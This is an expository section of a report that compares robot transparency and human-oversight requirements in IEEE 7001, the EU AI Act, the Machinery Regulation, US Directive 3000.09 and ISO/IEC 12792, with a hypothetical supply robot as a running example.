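The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, in March 2022. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft standard and the thinking behind it in *IEEE P7001*.

The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information to a stakeholder from the system "or its designers". The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and presented in a form meaningful to the recipient. A screen that shows "obstacle on left-hand track" after every right turn, even when there is no obstacle, would fail the honesty condition. Because information from designers counts, a printed manual can make a robot more transparent without any change to its screen.

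The draft has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For the public, level 1 requires a robot to identify itself as a machine, while certifiers need evidence of how the manufacturer tested it. These are the levels for users, in shortened form.

| Level | What users get |
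|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of a plain manual |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" |
| 5 | Not defined |

The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the published standard as having five levels for every group, so the final version probably adds the missing top level. The most likely candidate is continuous explanation, in which the robot explains itself without being asked.

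The same levels presumably apply to a trained supervisor such as the supply robot's operator, because Winfield and colleagues count the staff who run a hospital cleaning robot as users. The fit is awkward, though, since they describe users as non-experts and their main example is a vulnerable person with a care robot.

### The supply robot on the IEEE scale

One version of the supply robot might automatically show "turning right, tall object on left-hand track, arriving eight minutes late", but come with only a printed manual and be unable to answer questions. Another might show only a marker on a map but answer both "why" and "what if" questions. A literal reading of the draft puts the first robot at level 1 and the second at level 4. Yet an operator busy with another robot would probably learn about the detour from the first and miss it with the second.

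The level numbers also have different meanings from those in the SAT model. Level 3 for users covers the reasons for the robot's actions, which are Level 2 in SAT, and the robot gives them only after it has acted. Level 4 covers what the robot would do in hypothetical situations, which is close to projection in SAFE-AI. None of the defined levels requires the robot to show its live status, a predicted arrival time or its chance of success.

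These gaps partly follow from how the standard works. For each level, the assessor checks only whether the required property is demonstrably present. Two assessors should be able to agree that a robot has a "why" function, but they might disagree about how well its operators understand it, since that depends on the operators' training and how busy they are. The definition requires information to be honest and meaningful, but this test cannot confirm that it is. A "why" function could pass even if its fluent reasons had nothing to do with the robot's choice.

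Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters discussed the risk that an explanation, unlike a raw log of facts, can introduce errors or bias because it is the system's own interpretation. Winfield and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a manual alone is enough. Winfield and colleagues say that a claim of compliance alone is misleading and want manufacturers to report the level for each group. An ethical risk assessment should guide the choice of levels. For the fictional cleaning robot, they require levels 1 and 2 for users. They leave out levels 3 and 4 because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds will indicate. By the same reasoning, the supply robot would need at least level 3, because its detours can have several causes that look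 alike on a map.

The scales are independent of one another. For accident investigators, level 2 requires a log of sensor readings, user commands and movements, level 3 adds the robot's main decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. A manufacturer could therefore reach level 4 for investigators but only level 1 for users by storing the reason for every turn without showing any of these reasons to the operator. If it already stores them, displaying them should take fairly little extra work.

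Researchers have begun to use the standard in experiments. In *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, the more transparent condition followed the standard's specifications for non-expert users and the public. The robot gave more and better information, supported by gestures and by signs in the room. Similar experiments that compared robots at different levels of the standard, and then tested what people knew, would show whether a higher level leaves people better informed.

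### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Articles 13 and 14 set transparency and oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is the organisation or person using the system, such as a hospital. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's capabilities, accuracy, limits and known risks, and any features that help explain its output. For the supply robot, the instructions should mention that tall grass can look like a wall.

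Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. The provider has to design it, including its interface, so that they can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

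The last item requires more than a stop button. A robot that stops halfway along an embankment too narrow for it to turn around may not be in a safe state, so the designer might have to make it stop before the embankment or continue to the far side.

The item on automation bias is the hardest to check, and the Act doesn't specify a test for it, such as counting how many planted errors overseers catch. A provider could print a warning in the manual, but overseers who know about the bias may still rely on the system too much. Showing the system's reasons to satisfy Article 13 could even worsen the bias that Article 14 addresses, since people in the Western Australian experiments agreed with the software more when they saw its calculations.

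The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, also reflects legislators' reluctance to require a result. It rewrote the duty on AI literacy so that providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

### Which robots, and from when

The Omnibus didn't change the wording of Articles 13 and 14, but it postponed them and changed which robots they cover. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. The table gives an example of each main case.

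| Robot | Source of the transparency and oversight duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that identifies people from a distance by their faces, where the law allows it | Articles 13 and 14 (listed use) | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical robot with AI as a safety component | Articles 13 and 14 (medical device) | 2 August 2028 |
| Delivery or factory robot that is high-risk only as machinery | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
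| Drone with AI as a safety component | Aviation rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account | No single date |

A manufacturer that sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting these duties until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The European Commission can also limit the duties for a product, such as a surgical robot, if the safety law covering that product already gives at least equal protection.

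The supply robot would be in the third row if a civilian relief agency used it and its obstacle detector was a learned network that prevented collisions. Software that only wrote the messages on the operator's screen might not count as a safety component, because the Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance. The exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety. A false message can lead an operator to let a robot drive toward someone, so a manufacturer would be unwise to assume this software is exempt.

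### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, already contains requirements for autonomous machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes it as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, now that the Omnibus has moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission still has to add requirements that reflect those of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14.

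The regulation's existing text matches the research on operators more closely than the AI Act does. Under its ergonomics rules, a machine that has self-evolving behaviour and works with varying levels of autonomy should, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way. The regulation's examples are what the machine is going to do and why, which correspond to Levels 1 and 2 of the SAT model.

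Its rules for autonomous mobile machinery define a supervisor whose job is almost exactly that of the supply robot's operator. The machine must send the supervisor enough information for a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require their intervention. The machine must not be able to operate if this supervisory function is inactive.

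The duty to alert the supervisor addresses the silent robot that scored level 4 on the IEEE scale, but it depends on the robot detecting that something is wrong. A robot that mistakes grass for a wall may classify the detour as routine and send no alert. Having the robot announce every departure from the approved route would avoid this.

The supervisor's remote commands are limited to stopping and starting the machine or bringing it to a safe position and state. At the fork, the operator can therefore stop the robot from taking the right-hand track but cannot send it left. Better information about why the robot chose that track would help the operator decide whether to stop it, but correcting its route would require another control.

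### Military robots and Directive 3000.09

Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation covers robots built specifically for the military. The US Department of Defense issued its own policy for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the supply robot, though it would cover an armed escort vehicle.

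Under the 2023 directive, the interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The IEEE draft leaves open who must be able to understand the interface, but the directive specifies trained operators, so a display can pass even if it would confuse a novice. The directive's interface requirements explicitly include status but not the other SAT levels, reasons and predictions, although an operator arguably could not exercise judgment over the use of force without knowing why the weapon had selected a target.

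Other military policies are no more specific about what a display should show. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care.

The American wording may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the defence secretary how the department would reduce the risks of a rapid revision if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment. Shorter testing would matter for transparency because testers need time with trained operators to find out whether an interface is understandable. CSIS also wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software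 that combines sensor feeds and selects targets. If the department agreed, the interface requirements could extend to screens that recommend targets as well as those that control an armed vehicle.

### What each text would accept as transparent

The international standard ISO/IEC 12792 provides a taxonomy that names and defines the kinds of information people may need about an AI system. A relief agency and a manufacturer could use it to agree on what a document about the supply robot's training data or intended use should contain. The standard does not set a minimum amount of information or specify what an operator should see during a journey.

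In the table, the checks for Article 14 and the directive are partly suggestions, because neither text sets out a single test of understanding.

| Text | What counts as transparency | How someone could check it | Status | Reasoning | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 draft, user levels | Documentation, then answers on request | Look for the manual or try the function | Not required | On request, at level 3 | Hypothetical behaviour, at level 4 |
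| AI Act, Article 13 | Documentation and output that deployers can interpret | Inspect the design and instructions | Only as part of the output | Where needed to interpret the output | General accuracy and risks, but no forecast for each task |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human understanding, with the power to intervene | Test overseers with anomalies and planted errors | Enough to monitor the system | Only as far as interpretation needs it | Not named |
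| Machinery Regulation | An interface that informs and alerts | Assess the machine against the safety requirements | Required | Where relevant, for planned actions | Planned actions and impending danger |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | An interface that trained operators understand | Test the weapon with trained operators | Required | Not named | Not named |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Documentation in shared terms | Compare the documents with the taxonomy | Not required | Not required | Not required |

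Regulators could require a direct test of operators, but it would be expensive. Suppose a manufacturer had to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 90 per cent of trained operators would stop the supply robot when it made a wrong turn. It would need to test 29 operators if all of them succeeded, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. If one failed, it would need 46 in total. A test of this size is feasible, since Van de Merwe and colleagues recruited 34 ship navigators for a single experiment. But the manufacturer might have to repeat the test whenever it changed the display or retrained the obstacle detector, and a robot that receives new software every month would need a cheaper check between full tests.
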